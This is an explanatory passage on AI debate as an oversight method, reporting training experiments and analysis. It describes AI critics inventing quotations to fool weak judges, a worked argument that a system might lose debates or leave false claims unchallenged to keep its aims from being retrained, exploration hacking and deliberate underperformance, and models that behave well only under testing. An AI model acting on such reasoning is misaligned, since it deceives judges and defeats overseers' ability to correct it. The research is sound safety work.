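The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. A quotation is hard evidence only if the judge compares it with the original, which this judge could have done because it had the solution throughout.

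When the solver could give a rebuttal, training with the weakened judge made it nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals gave no advantage with the normal judge, so they seem to matter mainly when the judge can't detect a false objection without help. The style of the debates did not improve, though, and the solver answered the critic's bluffs with capital letters and accusations.

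A critic that can identify correct solutions may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's initial assessment may have been too hard to change, or its verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from. Economic models of opposed speakers leave out this difficulty by assuming that the judge understands any evidence she receives.

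Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many answers and choosing the ones that score best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model judged every pair. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten randomly drawn solutions selects the judge's top-rated solution overall 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw.

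In Arcadia Alignment's experiments on programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, but choosing the most effective critiques gave no clear further gain. The main results cover only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because a solver that trains for long enough can learn the blind spots of a fixed critic just as it learns those of a fixed judge, whereas choosing among 50 solutions does not change the solver.

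Kenton and colleagues also tested for convergence by matching solvers and critics from different stages of one training run against each other. Both sides improved early on, but after about 40% of training neither was clearly improving, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. The debaters had apparently settled into a stable pattern in which the solver tried to be right and the critic attacked whether or not the answer was correct.

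### Training that changes what the speaker wants

Training can change a speaker's aims, which the economic models usually take as fixed. A system that wants to keep its current aims may therefore have a reason to lose a debate.

Suppose an AI system expects to make 1,000 decisions after training. Judged by its current aims, each decision is worth 1 if training leaves those aims unchanged and 0.5 if training changes them. Winning a debate with a particular honest argument raises the chance of such a change by one in 1,000. The expected loss to the system is 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it would rather lose the debate unless it values the win itself at more than 0.5. It may not value the training score, which is only a signal for updating the weights.

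Opposed scores don't guarantee opposed interests when a model has aims beyond its score. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model played both solver and critic. If such a model wanted to protect its aims, it would have that goal in both roles, and as critic it might leave a false claim unchallenged. Milgrom and Roberts' argument for competition and Lipman and Seppi's rules for refutation both depend on a real conflict of interest between the speakers.

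So far, training has easily overridden aims set by a prompt. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. Early in training, one wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer," but the solvers came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Training overrode good instructions just as effectively. Critics given the standard prompt, which told them to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, ended up attacking as much as critics told to argue against the solver.

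Giving solvers their aims through prompts is a mild test because the solvers still sometimes gave correct answers, which training could then reward. A system resisting training would avoid the behavior that training was meant to reinforce, a strategy called *exploration hacking*. Brown, Kirch and colleagues created models to underperform on chosen topics, and found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of this underperformance.

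### After training ends

Users of the finished model get its answers without any debate, so the solver has to stay honest when no critic is present. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on problems the model had not trained on, so the improvement carried over to new questions of the same kind.

Models also carry bad habits over to new problems, perhaps more easily than useful skills. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model scored much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when the judge set the reward. They suggest that a judge often has the same weakness on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could then teach the model a habit that it uses on many others.

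These training experiments all used questions whose right answers the researchers could look up. Debate is meant for questions where they can't, such as whether a research plan is sound. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a correct one on such questions.

Buhl and colleagues propose handling changes after deployment by continuing to train the model while it is in use and using it only where no single error would be disastrous. Suppose one answer in 100 is dishonest. A research team that repeats its important experiments could probably tolerate that. An agent that made 1,000 decisions about a company's security would make about ten dishonest ones, and one might be enough to cause serious harm.

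They also suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. If two safety arguments each had a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, there would be only a 1% chance that both were wrong. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a model that has learned to tell a judge what she wants to hear may also have learned to behave well in tests.
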